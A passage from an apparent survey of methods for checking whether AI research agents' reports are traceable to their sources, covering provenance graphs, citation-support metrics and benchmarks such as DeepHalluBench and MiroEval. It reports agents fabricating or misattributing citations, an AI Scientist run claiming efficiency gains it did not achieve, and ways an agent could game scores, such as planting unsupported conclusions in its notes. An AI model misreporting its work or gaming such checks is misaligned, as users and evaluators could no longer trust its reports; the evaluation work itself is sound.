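*BrainPilot* (2026) describes a system for brain research that builds its graph as it works. After each subtask, an agent reports what it produced. A tool turns the report into a node, with references to the files and to the earlier steps the subtask built on, and infers further dependencies. The tool rejects later edits, circular dependencies and references to steps that don't exist. These rules stop an agent from rewriting its history, but they can't guarantee that the first report was accurate. Users can follow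 the graph live and correct an error before it spreads.

Both graphs mainly record steps and their products, but someone checking a report wants to start from a sentence in it. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*, logs let a grader reconstruct a run, graphs show the run's dependencies, and links between claims and evidence let the grader measure how well the evidence supports the claims.

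*From Fluent to Verifiable*, a position paper from February 2026, illustrates why the links to claims matter with a run of the AI Scientist, an automated research system. The agent was asked to train a neural network with fewer resources without losing accuracy. Its new method raised accuracy but needed 23 percent more computation and took 18 percent longer. In its paper, the agent nevertheless claimed to have improved training efficiency. The logs contained the code and the results, but no record of why the agent had treated higher accuracy as efficiency.

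The position paper proposes a graph G = (V, E) for each question. Its nodes V consist of sources S, reasoning steps R and claims C:

- A source node holds a web address or other identifier, an excerpt and the time of retrieval. No arrow leads into it.
- A reasoning node holds one inference, its type (deduction, induction or synthesis) and the name of the model that made it.
- A claim node holds a statement and its position in the report. No arrow leads out of it.

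The edges E also have types, which show whether one node supports, contradicts or refines another, or is a prerequisite for it. Each "supports" edge has a strength between 0 and 1. To check a claim c, a grader follows the edges backwards from c and collects every node that leads to it. The paper calls the result the provenance path π(c), although it often branches. Suppose the cargo-bike report gives an average price of €4,500. The path leads back to a deduction, and from there to two sources, one with the market's value of €180 million and one with the number of bikes sold, 40,000.

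### Four measures, and an example with five claims

*From Fluent to Verifiable* defines four measures on this graph.

Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path from sources through reasoning to the report:

PCov = |{c ∈ C : π(c) is complete}| / |C|

Provenance soundness is the share of citations that hold up. P is the set of all pairs in which a claim c cites a source s, v(c, s) is a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the source implies the claim, and τ is a threshold that depends on the field:

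PSnd = |{(c, s) ∈ P : v(c, s) > τ}| / |P|

Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the agent reports, where K is the set of all such conflicts and D the set of those reported:

CTran = |D| / |K|

Audit effort (AEff) is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim using its path and sources, measured on a representative sample of the claims.

The following invented graph has five claims. Each of the first four has a path through one reasoning node to one source, which the report cites.

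| Claim in the report | Source at the end of the path | Complete path? | Does the source support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Danish market was worth €180 million in 2024 | Trade association's page | Yes | Yes |
| Danes bought 40,000 electric cargo bikes in 2024 | Statistics office's table | Yes | Yes |
| Danish sales doubled after the subsidy | Study of sales in Copenhagen | Yes | No |
| The largest manufacturer opened a second factory in 2023 | Company's annual report | Yes | Yes |
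| One Danish family in ten owns a cargo bike | None | No | No source |

Four of the five claims have a complete path, so coverage is 4/5 = 0.8. One of these four, the claim about Danish sales, cites a study that covers only Copenhagen. Coverage counts its path as complete because the agent retrieved the study and reasoned from it. The mismatch lowers only soundness, which is 3/4 = 0.75 because three of the four citations support their claims. The claim about families has no citation, so it lowers coverage but doesn't affect soundness. A grader needs both scores because an agent could raise its soundness by removing its weakest citations.

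The two measures are easy to confuse. *From Fluent to Verifiable* explains the soundness score of 0.25 in its own example in two different ways. The score is based on one valid citation out of four in a caption, but on one claim out of four with a complete path in the main text, although the example has only three claims.

Suppose the agent also retrieved a bank's estimate of €140 million for the same market but left it out of the report. The sources contain one conflict and the report mentions none, so contradiction transparency is 0/1 = 0. A grader has to find the conflicts before calculating this score. Any the grader misses are not counted in K, which makes the agent look more open than it was. If the sources contain no conflicts, the formula divides by zero and gives no score.

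Suppose an expert needs 1, 1, 6 and 2 minutes to check the four claims with a path, so the average audit effort is 2.5 minutes. The claim about sales takes longest because the expert has to read the study to notice its limits. Since human time is expensive, the paper suggests counting the steps and sources in a path instead. In this graph the count is the same for all four claims, so it would not show that the sales claim takes longer to check. An agent could also lower the count by leaving reasoning steps out of the graph.

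Soundness also has a problem with claims that need several sources. If the agent adds the average price of €4,500, coverage rises to 5/6, about 0.83. But neither the market's value nor the number of bikes implies the price on its own. Read literally, the formula tests each source separately, so both new citations fail and soundness falls to 3/6 = 0.5, although the calculation is correct. The attribution test by Rashkin and colleagues, described earlier, avoids this by considering the source passages together.

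*From Fluent to Verifiable* argues that ordinary logs record actions and outputs, but not why an agent made a choice or how a piece of evidence supports a claim. Some practitioners consider logs sufficient because they are cheap and easy to collect. Others object that graphs cost too much to maintain. In response, the paper cites one system in which a graph-based representation of the task lowered costs and raised success rates, and another in which graph-based memory improved multi-step reasoning. Those results are about how well agents complete tasks, so they are weak evidence on the cost of recording support for every claim.

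### Tool logs and stated reasoning

A trace contains both tool-call logs and the model's reasoning text. When the agent searches or opens a page, the program that carries out the request can store the query, the address and the text that came back. These entries may have gaps, as in the forum post, but the model does not write them. The model generates the reasoning text, just as it generates the report, and this text may not show what determined the agent's choices.

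Graders can test part of this text against the tool log. If the agent writes "I compared this figure with the statistics office's table" and the log contains no sign of the table, the statement is false. A stated reason, such as "I chose the association's figure because it was more recent", is harder to test. The log can show that the agent opened both pages and that the association's figure was newer, but the agent may have chosen that figure because it appeared in its training data.

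The 2026 evidence that stated reasoning can differ from what determined an output comes mainly from arguments, such as those in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, and from narrow experiments, such as Khan and Bhuyan's test of citations.

An evaluator can fill a provenance graph's source nodes from the tool log and its claim nodes from the report, but the reasoning nodes depend on the model's own account. This limits what the graph can establish. An agent could write a claim from memory, find a page on the same subject and add a plausible inference to connect them. The path would still count as complete when measuring coverage. It is therefore safer to take source nodes only from the tool log and to have someone other than the agent judge whether each source supports its claim.

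It also helps to store the two kinds of record separately. AgentTrace, a logging scheme covered in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, divides records into operational, cognitive and contextual logs. For commercial agents, stated reasoning is often a step further removed from the model's work, because OpenAI's API gives developers only a summary of the reasoning.

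## Tracing a claim to its source

A grader who has the pages from a run can take a sentence from the report and look for the passage behind it. Most checkers built for this job split the text into atomic claims, attach the citations to them, and choose which evidence to search. They then find passages relevant to each claim, decide whether the passages support it, and label the claim. Software does almost all of this because one run can contain hundreds of claims. The choices made in these steps can turn a pass into a failure.

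### From sentences to claims with citations

Zhan and colleagues split a text into claims, then have a language model revise them so that each makes sense without the surrounding text. For example, "They doubled after 2022" would become "Danish sales of electric cargo bikes doubled after 2022".

Models often attach a citation to only part of a claim. In one example from Wallat and colleagues, a model answers a question about the biggest penguin and attaches a citation to the word "tallest". The checker has to work out that the claim is "The emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world". In another example, a model answers a question about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* spends in a coma. It attaches three sources to the title, which was already in the question, and none to the answer, three months. A checker that averages over all citations would give this answer a good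 score, although the one fact the user asked for has no source.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) does this step without a language model. Its parser finds links and numbered references by their formatting and splits the report into sentences. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the parser also applies it to all the preceding sentences that have none. Writers often intend this, but not always. Suppose an agent writes two sentences from memory and a third from a web page, then links to the page. All three sentences will be tested against the page, and the first two may be reported as false citations. A stricter parser would report them as having no source. Because the parser works with whole sentences, one wrong number can also fail a sentence that contains two other facts.

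### One claim and three evidence scopes

Take the claim that the Danish market for electric cargo bikes was worth €180 million in 2024. The agent opened the trade association's page, copied the figure and cited the page. It also opened a newspaper article with the same figure, which it did not cite. A week later, the association revised its estimate to €195 million. Three checkers that work after the revision could reach three verdicts:

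| Evidence scope | What the checker finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The cited page as it stands today | €195 million | Unsupported |
| Everything retrieved in the run | €180 million, but only in the newspaper article | Misattributed |
| The open web | Both figures | In conflict |

Onweller and colleagues fetch the cited page when they evaluate the report, so their method would fail the claim. Zhan and colleagues' DeepHalluBench also starts from the cited page but then searches everything the agent retrieved. It would find the figure in the article and mark the claim as citing the wrong source. *MiroEval*'s fact-checking agent searches the open web and would probably find that sources disagree. All three methods would take a point from the agent even though it made no mistake.

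A dated copy of the page would prevent the first two of these verdicts. Onweller and colleagues acknowledge that cited pages can change or disappear and that this makes their results harder to reproduce. DeepHalluBench probably has the same problem, since its evaluators presumably had to fetch the sources' text after the run.

Checking a claim against the cited page repeats what a reader would do after clicking the link, and checking it against everything the agent retrieved helps explain a failure. Neither check can show that a source is wrong. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) examines this risk by testing whether agents adopt misleading but credible-looking material as a conclusion. A search of the open web could expose such a claim as false, but it cannot show where the agent got it.

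A system may cite only a small part of what it read. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, an analysis of about 14,000 conversations with search-enabled models, found that Perplexity's Sonar visited around 10 relevant pages per query and cited only three or four. A checker that follows the links would miss the other six or seven. In the same logs, Gemini fetched no pages for 34 percent of its answers and GPT-4o fetched none for 24 percent, so none of the claims in those answers can be traced to a source. These were older chat models answering everyday questions, and research agents search far more.

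### How a checker finds and judges a passage

A research run can retrieve hundreds of documents, and having a language model read all of them for every claim would cost too much. Zhan and colleagues cut each document into chunks of 15 sentences. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, compares the claim with each chunk and discards those with a similarity below 0.4. A second model ranks the remaining chunks, and the checker keeps the best five.

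These settings matter because a checker that misses the right passage will treat a supported claim as fabricated. Zhan and colleagues tried several similarity thresholds on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia. The pipeline's verdicts were 95.2 percent accurate with a threshold of 0.4, but 80.3 percent accurate with 0.7. Chunks shorter than five sentences also worked less well, probably because they separated facts from the context needed to interpret them.

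The checker then decides whether a chunk supports the claim. It first runs the chunk and the claim through a small model trained for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text follows from another. If the model is more than 99 percent confident that the claim follows, the checker accepts it. This step settled about 40 percent of the claims in two tests. A large language model judges the rest, with instructions to accept a claim when the case is ambiguous. The checker may therefore undercount unsupported claims.

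A claim passes if any single document supports it. A correct calculation from two sources, such as the average price of €4,500, will probably fail because neither source supports it alone. It also fails under the soundness formula.

### Working links and unsupported facts

Onweller and colleagues, who work at the consulting firm PwC, used their method to compare 14 models. Each model ran as a research agent with web search on questions from a pool of 130. For every citation, the evaluators tested whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. An LLM judge made the last two decisions. It failed a claim if the page contradicted the facts, lacked them or left them uncertain. These are the results for five of the models, in percent:

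| Model | Link opens | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| OSS-120B | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

GPT-5.4 almost always cited a working page on the right topic, but fewer than half of its claims passed the check against that page. A reader who clicked a few links and read only the headlines would probably be reassured. In some of the failures, the model may have invented the claim or attributed it to the wrong source. In others, the page may have changed, or the parser may have attached the sentence to the wrong link.

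Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls the agent could make. With at most two calls, the cited page supported 78.6 percent of GPT-5.4's claims. That share fell to 45.9 percent with 10 calls and 16.7 percent with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80.0 percent with two calls to 57.9 percent with 150. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed at 92 percent or higher throughout. The paper attributes the decline in support to information overload, in which a model with many sources mixes up what each of them contains.

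That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. An agent that has done more research may also make more specific claims, which are harder to support in full. An agent limited to two calls also can't cite many pages, and the paper doesn't report how many citations the 78.6 percent figure is based on. GPT-5.4 declined only from 45.9 to 37.2 percent between 10 and 100 calls, so most of its decline happened below 10 calls and above 100.

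### Two matrices for one answer

Checking the cited page doesn't show whether another source supports the claim. *DeepTRACE* checks all the sources that a system lists with its answer. It builds two matrices, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. In the citation matrix C, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source. In the factual-support matrix S, a cell is 1 if the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. An LLM judge fills in S by comparing every statement with every source.

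Suppose an answer about cargo bikes has three statements and lists three sources. Its citation matrix is:

| C | Association's page | Copenhagen study | Manufacturer's annual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Danish market was worth €180 million | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Danish sales doubled after the subsidy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The largest manufacturer opened a second factory | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three sources mention the value of the market. The study covers only Copenhagen, so it does not support the statement about Danish sales. The factory appears only in the annual report. This gives the support matrix:

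| S | Association's page | Copenhagen study | Manufacturer's annual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Danish market was worth €180 million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Danish sales doubled after the subsidy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The largest manufacturer opened a second factory | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Citation accuracy is the share of citations that the sources bear out. With ⊙ for multiplication cell by cell and Σ for the sum of all cells, it is

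Σ(C ⊙ S) / ΣC = 1/3

Citation thoroughness is the share of all possible correct citations that the answer contains:

Σ(C ⊙ S) / ΣS = 1/4

The matrices show that the two citations fail for different reasons. A listed source supports the statement about the factory, but the answer cites a different one. The statement about Danish sales has an empty row in S, so no listed source supports it. *DeepTRACE* counts statements with empty rows as unsupported, here one in three. It also finds the minimum number of sources needed to cover all the supported statements. Here the annual report alone would be enough, and it is the only listed source the answer doesn't cite.

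Thoroughness is a questionable goal. If the agent cited the association for the market's value and the annual report for the factory, and dropped the claim about sales, every statement would have a correct citation. Thoroughness would still be only 2/4 because two other sources mention the market's value, though few readers would want three links for one number.

*DeepTRACE* ran 303 questions through nine public search systems and research agents, with results as of August 2025. Among the research agents, OpenAI's had the highest citation accuracy, at 79.1 percent, and the lowest share of unsupported statements, at 12.5 percent. The evaluation left out the roughly 15 percent of URLs whose text it could not retrieve.

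Some of the other results are hard to interpret. Perplexity's agent had a citation accuracy of 58.0 percent, but 97.5 percent of its relevant statements had no support in any listed source. *DeepTRACE* excludes irrelevant statements, such as "That's a great question!", from the second figure. The agent's answers averaged about 30 statements and six citations, so three or four citations per answer should have been accurate, and it would be odd if nearly all of those belonged to irrelevant statements. The paper also gives two different citation accuracies for Gemini, 50.3 percent and 40.3 percent. The matrices are useful for organising a check, but these numbers are a weak basis for ranking products.

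### Misattributed or made up

The sources listed with an answer may leave out pages the agent opened, so a statement with an empty row in *DeepTRACE* can still have a source elsewhere in the run. Zhan and colleagues search all the documents the agent retrieved and also check the claims in its interim summaries. They do this in two rounds.

In round one, the checker compares each cited claim in the report with the documents cited for it, and each intermediate claim with everything the agent retrieved. If a claim has support, the checker stores the claim in one memory and the supporting chunks in another.

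In round two, the checker returns to the claims that failed:

- If the claim has a citation, the checker searches all retrieved documents. If one of them supports the claim, the label is misattribution. If none does, it is fabrication.
- If the claim is an intermediate one, the checker retrieves the 10 most similar claims from the memory of supported claims. A language model then judges whether the failed claim is consistent with them. If it isn't, the label is fabrication.

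Intermediate claims need a separate test because many of them are reflections on the research. For example, "The sales figures and the market estimate point in the same direction" appears on no web page, but it may follow from two claims that the checker has already accepted. The memory contains only supported claims, so the agent can't use one invented claim to justify another. The test is lenient in other ways. The model may also accept a reasonable next step or common knowledge, so a fact that the agent remembered from training could pass.

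The grounding score adds the two kinds of error and divides by the number of claims, so a lower score is better:

H_G = (fabricated claims + misattributed claims) / all claims

For example, a report might have 20 cited claims. In round one, the checker finds that the cited pages support 14 of them but not the other six. In round two, it finds support for three of the six on other pages that the agent retrieved, and no support for the remaining three. The report therefore has three misattributions and three fabrications, and its score is (3 + 3)/20 = 0.30. A checker limited to the cited pages would also find six failures but could not tell misattributions from fabrications. A checker that searched all the retrieved pages in round one would accept 17 claims and report a failure rate of only 0.15.

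The example counts only claims in the report, while DeepHalluBench counts claims from the whole run. If this run also had 80 intermediate claims, four of them fabricated, the score would be (6 + 4)/100 = 0.10, even though the report would be the same. An agent that displays many well-supported notes can thus get a good score despite a poor report. The runs the annotators audited averaged 286 claims each.

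Zhan and colleagues chose tasks on which agents were likely to fail. They collected 322 candidates from three existing benchmarks, ran two open-source agents on all of them, and kept the 75 tasks with the highest average error scores, 25 from each benchmark. The scores covered planning and the use of evidence as well as grounding. They made another 25 tasks by altering a condition in a solvable question, such as a date, so that no answer existed, and checked each one by hand. Half of the 100 tasks are open-ended, and half have a short answer or none.

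Six agents took the test:

| Agent | Fabrication | Misattribution | Grounding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.220 |
| Perplexity | 0.098 | 0.122 | 0.220 |
| OpenAI | 0.146 | 0.075 | 0.221 |
| Qwen | 0.115 | 0.114 | 0.228 |
| Grok | 0.151 | 0.126 | 0.277 |
| Salesforce | 0.106 | 0.214 | 0.320 |

Gemini, Perplexity and OpenAI have almost the same grounding score but make different mistakes. OpenAI's agent misattributes least but fabricates the second most, after Grok. A developer can reduce misattribution by having the agent keep better track of its sources between the notes and the report, since it has already found the evidence. To avoid fabrication, the agent has to do more research or leave the claim out.

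These rates should not be read as typical of everyday use, because the tasks were selected for difficulty. Nor do they show whether an agent was any help. Salesforce's agent has the second-lowest fabrication rate, but it answered none of the 25 solvable short-answer questions correctly and reported that no answer existed for 80 percent of all the short-answer tasks. An agent that attempts little has less occasion to invent things. (It may also neglect evidence it has found, which DeepHalluBench scores separately.)

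### The right document and the wrong place

All these methods accept a citation to a whole page or document. That is reasonable for a short news article, but a reader given a link to a 200-page annual report still has to find the evidence in it. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can also show where the evidence is. It has 1,897 questions about 711 PDF files averaging about 41 pages. A model receives images of the pages, answers the question and draws a box around each piece of evidence. The model does not search the web, so the benchmark tests citing but not research.

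To find out which evidence matters, Ma and colleagues hid one element at a time, such as a paragraph or a table, and had a strong model answer the question again. If the model now failed, they classed the element as crucial. A response passes their strict test if its answer scores at least 4 out of 5 and its citation meets either of two conditions. The boxes must match at least 60 percent of the crucial elements, or an LLM judge must give the cited evidence at least 4 out of 5 for how well it supports the answer. The second condition lets a model pass by citing a different passage that also supports the answer.

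GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 for its answers but 59.0 on the strict test. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best strict score, got 86.1 and 76.0, and Qwen3.6-Plus got 85.9 and 17.5. The two scores are not fully comparable, because the answer score is an average out of 100 that gives some credit for half-right answers, while the strict score is the percentage of responses that pass. So part of GPT-5.4's 28-point gap would remain even with perfect citations.

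Among the failures that Ma and colleagues analysed, imprecise boxes accounted for only 1 to 5 percent, depending on the model. Boxes on the wrong page or around the wrong element accounted for 35 to 52 percent, and wrong answers accounted for most of the rest. Still, coordinates may be an unnatural way for a language model to cite evidence. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) proposes that the model quote the evidence and that software find the quotation on the page. Web research agents could do the same, which would also give a checker the exact words to look for.

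### Support for what the model already knew

Even a citation to the exact sentence doesn't prove that the model relied on it. The methods described so far in this section test only whether the source supports the claim. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the source also helped to cause the claim. If a citation is unfaithful, the agent might have written the same number even if the source had contained a different one.

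Wallat and colleagues tested faithfulness with Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to cite its sources. The model answered questions using Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase that it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage without any context and ran the question again. The model cited the altered passage for that phrase 12 percent of the time when the passage was chosen at random, 57 percent when the model had considered the passage relevant but not cited it, and 55 percent when it had cited the passage for something else. The paper's headline figure of 57 percent is therefore the highest of the three rates at which the model cited a passage for an added phrase, not the share of ordinary citations that it added after the fact.

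A claim that faithfully cites a source should also change when the source does. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tests this by picking a value that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replacing it with a false one throughout the passages, and running the model again. Suppose the experimenters change €180 million to €240 million. If the model now answers €240 million, it must have used the passages. If it still answers €180 million, they attribute the claim to memory. They discard cases where the model gives both values or neither, and exclude questions that already contain the value.

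This test is more direct than planting a phrase, but it forces the model to choose between its memory and the passages. A model might normally rely on both, and fall back on memory alone only when a passage contradicts what it learned in training. The test would classify that claim as coming from memory even if the original passage had played a part. The test is also hard to apply to a commercial research agent, because outsiders can't change a number on every website the agent might visit. They would need an agent that searches a fixed library of documents.

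*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), on legal reasoning, points out that a model can invent a citation while its verdict follows the real authority, or cite a real and accurate authority that had no effect on its verdict. Checking whether the cited case exists would catch only the invented citation.

Another approach is to look inside the model. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) uses activation patching, which replaces the signals in one part of a model with those from another run to see what changes. The paper uses this method to find the parts that influence when the model cites, then tries to induce citations or suppress spurious ones. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Google don't give to users of their research agents.

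Training a model to search does not seem to solve the problem by itself. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the three search agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested were neither clearly better nor worse than the original model. In the twelfth, an agent called R-Search did worse by 3.0 percentage points. The agents' training rewards did not depend on whether the cited passage had produced the sentence.

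## Comparing the report with the research that produced it

Checking claims one at a time shows which sentences have a source, but it is less useful for judging whether the report as a whole presents what the agent found. To judge this, *MiroEval* uses a language model to extract key findings from both the report and the trace, and an LLM judge compares the two sets.

### Three alignment scores

The judge gives three scores for how well the report and the research match:

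- Process to report (P→R) measures whether the main findings of the research reached the report. It is low if the agent found something useful and left it out.
- Report to process (R→P) measures whether the report's main conclusions have enough support in the trace. It is low if the report overstates the findings or adds conclusions that didn't come from the research.
- Contradiction detection measures whether the agent noticed and resolved conflicts between its sources.

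Suppose the trace of the cargo-bike run contains four findings: the market was worth €180 million, a bank estimates it at €140 million, sales in Copenhagen doubled after the subsidy, and the largest manufacturer opened a second factory. The report leaves out the bank's estimate and presents the other three findings. It also adds two conclusions, that the market will double by 2030 and that Danes prefer bikes with three wheels. If m is the number of findings that match, p the number in the trace and r the number in the report, a simple count gives

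P→R = m/p = 3/4 and R→P = m/r = 3/5

The contradiction score would also be low because the agent ignored a conflict between two estimates.

Both fractions have the same numerator, so R→P is lower whenever the report has more findings than the trace. That can happen because the agent added conclusions, or because the language model extracts findings more readily from a polished report than from a messy log.

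According to its code repository, *MiroEval* has a language model rate the process from 1 to 10 rather than counting matches. The published scores appear to be the average ratings multiplied by ten.

### How the process score adds up

With P for the trace and R for the report, the process score is

S_process = α S_intrinsic(P) + (1 − α) S_align(P, R)

S_intrinsic is the average of five ratings of the research itself, for breadth of search, analytical depth, refinement of earlier conclusions, critical thinking and efficiency. S_align is the average of the three alignment scores. The published totals fit equal weights, or α = 1/2. For example, MiroThinker-H1 has 70.4 for intrinsic quality and 78.9 for alignment. These average 74.65, and its published process score is 74.7. Qwen's scores of 70.2 and 52.1 are a better test of the weights because they are further apart. They average 61.15, and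 the published score is 61.1. With α = 0.6, it would have been 63.0.

With these weights, R→P makes up a sixth of the process score and an eighteenth of the overall score. If Doubao, the agent with the lowest R→P score, matched the highest R→P score, its overall score would rise by only 1.5 points. Readers interested in traceability therefore need to look at the R→P score itself.

These are the results of six of the 13 systems on the 70 tasks without attachments, from reports collected in March 2026:

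| System | P→R | R→P | Difference | Contradiction detection | Process score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 | 87.0 | 63.3 | 23.7 | 86.4 | 74.7 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 83.6 | 59.0 | 24.6 | 79.9 | 73.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 Research | 81.0 | 47.1 | 33.9 | 73.5 | 66.0 |
| Grok Deep Research | 74.6 | 42.2 | 32.4 | 64.6 | 58.3 |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus Deep Research | 59.6 | 39.7 | 19.9 | 56.9 | 61.1 |
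| Doubao Deep Research | 65.7 | 36.8 | 28.9 | 54.2 | 53.1 |

All 13 systems score lower on R→P than on P→R, which *MiroEval* calls the traceability gap. It also appears on the 30 tasks with attachments, where OpenAI's product scores 77.2 on P→R and 56.2 on R→P, and Claude scores 78.9 and 49.3.

Qwen has the smallest gap, but only because its P→R score is the lowest of all. Its intrinsic quality is almost the same as MiroThinker-H1's, and so is its breadth of search (74.4 against 74.9), but its R→P score is nearly 24 points lower. An agent can evidently do research that the judge considers respectable and then write a report that doesn't reflect it well.

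More searching may not help much with this. *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026) compares deep research with retrieval-augmented generation, a simpler method in which a model answers from passages retrieved for it. Deep research had higher or comparable scores for linking evidence to the report, but its advantage came more from picking out the right evidence and ignoring the irrelevant than from finding more relevant evidence.

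The other two alignment scores are more favourable to agents than they may seem. P→R covers only what an agent established, so the score doesn't fall if the agent retrieves an important page and never uses it. Contradiction detection covers only the conflicts an agent came across, and an agent that looks for evidence on one side will come across few. *DeepTRACE* found that research agents' answers to debate questions were highly one-sided.

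### An inland sea in the Tarim Basin

One worked case in *MiroEval* shows what the judge compares. The user asked what would happen to the climate if the Tarim Basin, a desert region in western China, became an inland sea connected to the Indian Ocean. The agent had to use historical parallels and quantitative evidence, some of it from attached material.

MiroThinker-H1 read the attachment first and noted that the new waterway would have to cross the Pamir and Karakoram mountains. It used this constraint to guide its research. It looked for comparable cases, read climate studies, analysed the mechanisms and then wrote the report. The evaluators extracted four groups of findings from its trace:

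- evidence from inland seas that exist today
- parallels from the climates of the distant past
- evidence from places that became drier when a sea retreated
- explanations from climate models of how air circulation would change

After settling on a direction, H1 spent most of its effort reading and did little more searching. The judge could link most of the report's main claims to H1's findings.

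MiroThinker-1.7 collected more numbers but organised them less well, and its report went beyond the evidence in places. A third version of MiroThinker relied on broad searches for parallels and read little. Its report gave several numerical ranges that the retrieved evidence didn't directly support, and the evaluators considered them placeholders. Someone who read only the report could easily mistake such a range for the result of a climate study.

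H1 also did better on the task about graduates' employers, for a similar reason. It found the public data too incomplete for a reliable ranking, so it offered a set of likely major employers instead of a top ten. The other two versions drew more conclusions than their research supported. Such restraint improves R→P, but it may disappoint a user who asked for a ranking.

All the agents in these two cases are MiroMind's, and MiroMind chose the cases. The cases illustrate the method but are poor evidence that H1 is better than its competitors.

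### What a score of 63.3 means

MiroThinker-H1's R→P score of 63.3 is an average of ratings for how well the trace supports a report's main conclusions. It doesn't mean that 36.7 percent of the claims lack a source, because most claims in a report are details rather than main conclusions. A report could give fifty figures, each with a source in the trace, and still get a low rating because its three main conclusions go beyond what the trace supports. Some invented details could also go unpenalized in a report whose conclusions are sound.

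Checks of individual claims give quite different results. If OpenAI's R→P score of 59.0 were a share of claims, 41 percent of its claims would have no support in the trace. Zhan and colleagues measured a fabrication rate of about 15 percent for it, even on tasks chosen for their difficulty. The two figures come from different tasks and count different things, so the gap between them is not meaningful. The two measures can also rank products differently. OpenAI's agent has a better R→P score than Gemini's, which is 50.6, but a higher fabrication rate.

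A high R→P score doesn't guarantee good evidence either. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a claim in which a research system called Xcientist attributed two findings to earlier work on a method called MACLA. The wording appeared in a summary the system had stored during its research. But the record contained no abstract, full text or search result from the earlier work, so the human and automated reviewers both classed the claim as unverifiable.

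A judge who accepts an agent's notes as support might give a good rating to a claim that appears only in those notes. *MiroEval*'s input format puts the whole trace in one text field, so the format itself doesn't separate the agent's notes from the text it retrieved. An agent could improve its R→P score by writing unsupported conclusions into its notes before writing the report.

### Possible explanations of the gap

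The *MiroEval* paper gives three possible reasons for the gap: reasoning that the agent didn't write down, hallucination, and steps missing from the log. The team's *MiroEval* blog post is blunter and states that models "routinely make things up when writing", though it then lists the same three reasons. The scores don't show that invention is the main one. Knowledge from training and errors in grading could also contribute, and each explanation predicts something different:

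| Explanation | What an evaluator should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| The model remembered the claim from training | The model can state the claim without any tools, and the gap shrinks on subjects it can't know about |
| The agent made a sound inference but didn't write it down | The claim follows from the retrieved pages, and it changes if their content changes |
| The agent invented the claim | No retrieved page implies it, the model can't reliably repeat it, and it is often false |
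| The log leaves out steps | The claim gains support when the evaluator sees a fuller log of the same run |
| The judge is too strict, or extracts findings unevenly | The judge also finds fault with reports that contain nothing but findings from the trace |

Some evidence suggests that steps are missing from the traces. Where a product displayed no structured trace, *MiroEval* reconstructed one from whatever was visible. Grok has the third-lowest R→P score even though its reports are the shortest, so verbosity probably isn't the reason. Part of the reason may be that Grok's interface hides its planning steps. The three versions of MiroThinker are all among the top four on R→P, which may be because they do better research or because their interface shows more of it.

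The grading may explain part of the gap between P→R and R→P. The gap is between 22 and 26 points for nine of the 13 systems, although these systems differ a lot in quality. A judge that is stricter on one question than on the other would produce this pattern, but so would a habit that all the agents share, such as adding background and interpretation when they write. The choice of judge clearly affects the scores, since replacing GPT with Gemini raised the process scores by about 17 to 21 points.

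Unwritten inference probably accounts for a good part of the gap, because 17 of the 100 tasks call for a decision or recommendation and 16 for a comparison. If a user asks which of three cities is best for a new bicycle shop, there may be no web page with the answer, so the agent has to work it out. A careful agent would record its reasoning, but many probably go straight from their notes to the recommendation.

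Memory is harder to assess because *MiroEval*'s filter for tasks that need research doesn't prevent a model from adding background from memory to its report. The fabrication rates in DeepHalluBench leave little doubt that models invent content, but they don't show how much of *MiroEval*'s gap this causes.

### A test to separate the explanations

Evaluators could separate these explanations by running an agent they control on a fixed library of documents. One part of *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a suitable setting, built to compare how much of a subject different models cover. The agents can search and open pages only in a copy of English Wikipedia from July 2026. The models' own web search is off, every model has the same budget, and the software records the evidence.

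In a setting like this, the test could have five steps:

1. Grade each report against the full log, then against a reduced copy that contains only what a commercial product would display. If a conclusion has support only in the full log, missing records explain the failure.
2. Ask people to write control reports using only findings from the log, and have the judge grade them. The conclusions that the judge rejects give an estimate of how often it makes mistakes.
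3. Give the retrieved pages to a human expert and ask whether each remaining conclusion follows from them.
4. Put the question behind each conclusion to the same model several times without any tools.
5. Change the relevant facts in the library and run the agent again, as in *Cited but Unused*. A conclusion that stays the same probably came from memory.

Suppose the judge finds no support in the reduced logs for 40 of 100 conclusions. The full logs might support 10 of them, and the control reports might suggest that about 8 more are grading errors. Of the remaining 22, perhaps 9 follow from the retrieved pages and 8 come from the model's memory. The last 5 have no apparent origin and are likely inventions, especially if the agent reaches different conclusions each time it runs. A large gap could therefore contain little invention, though it could also contain a lot.

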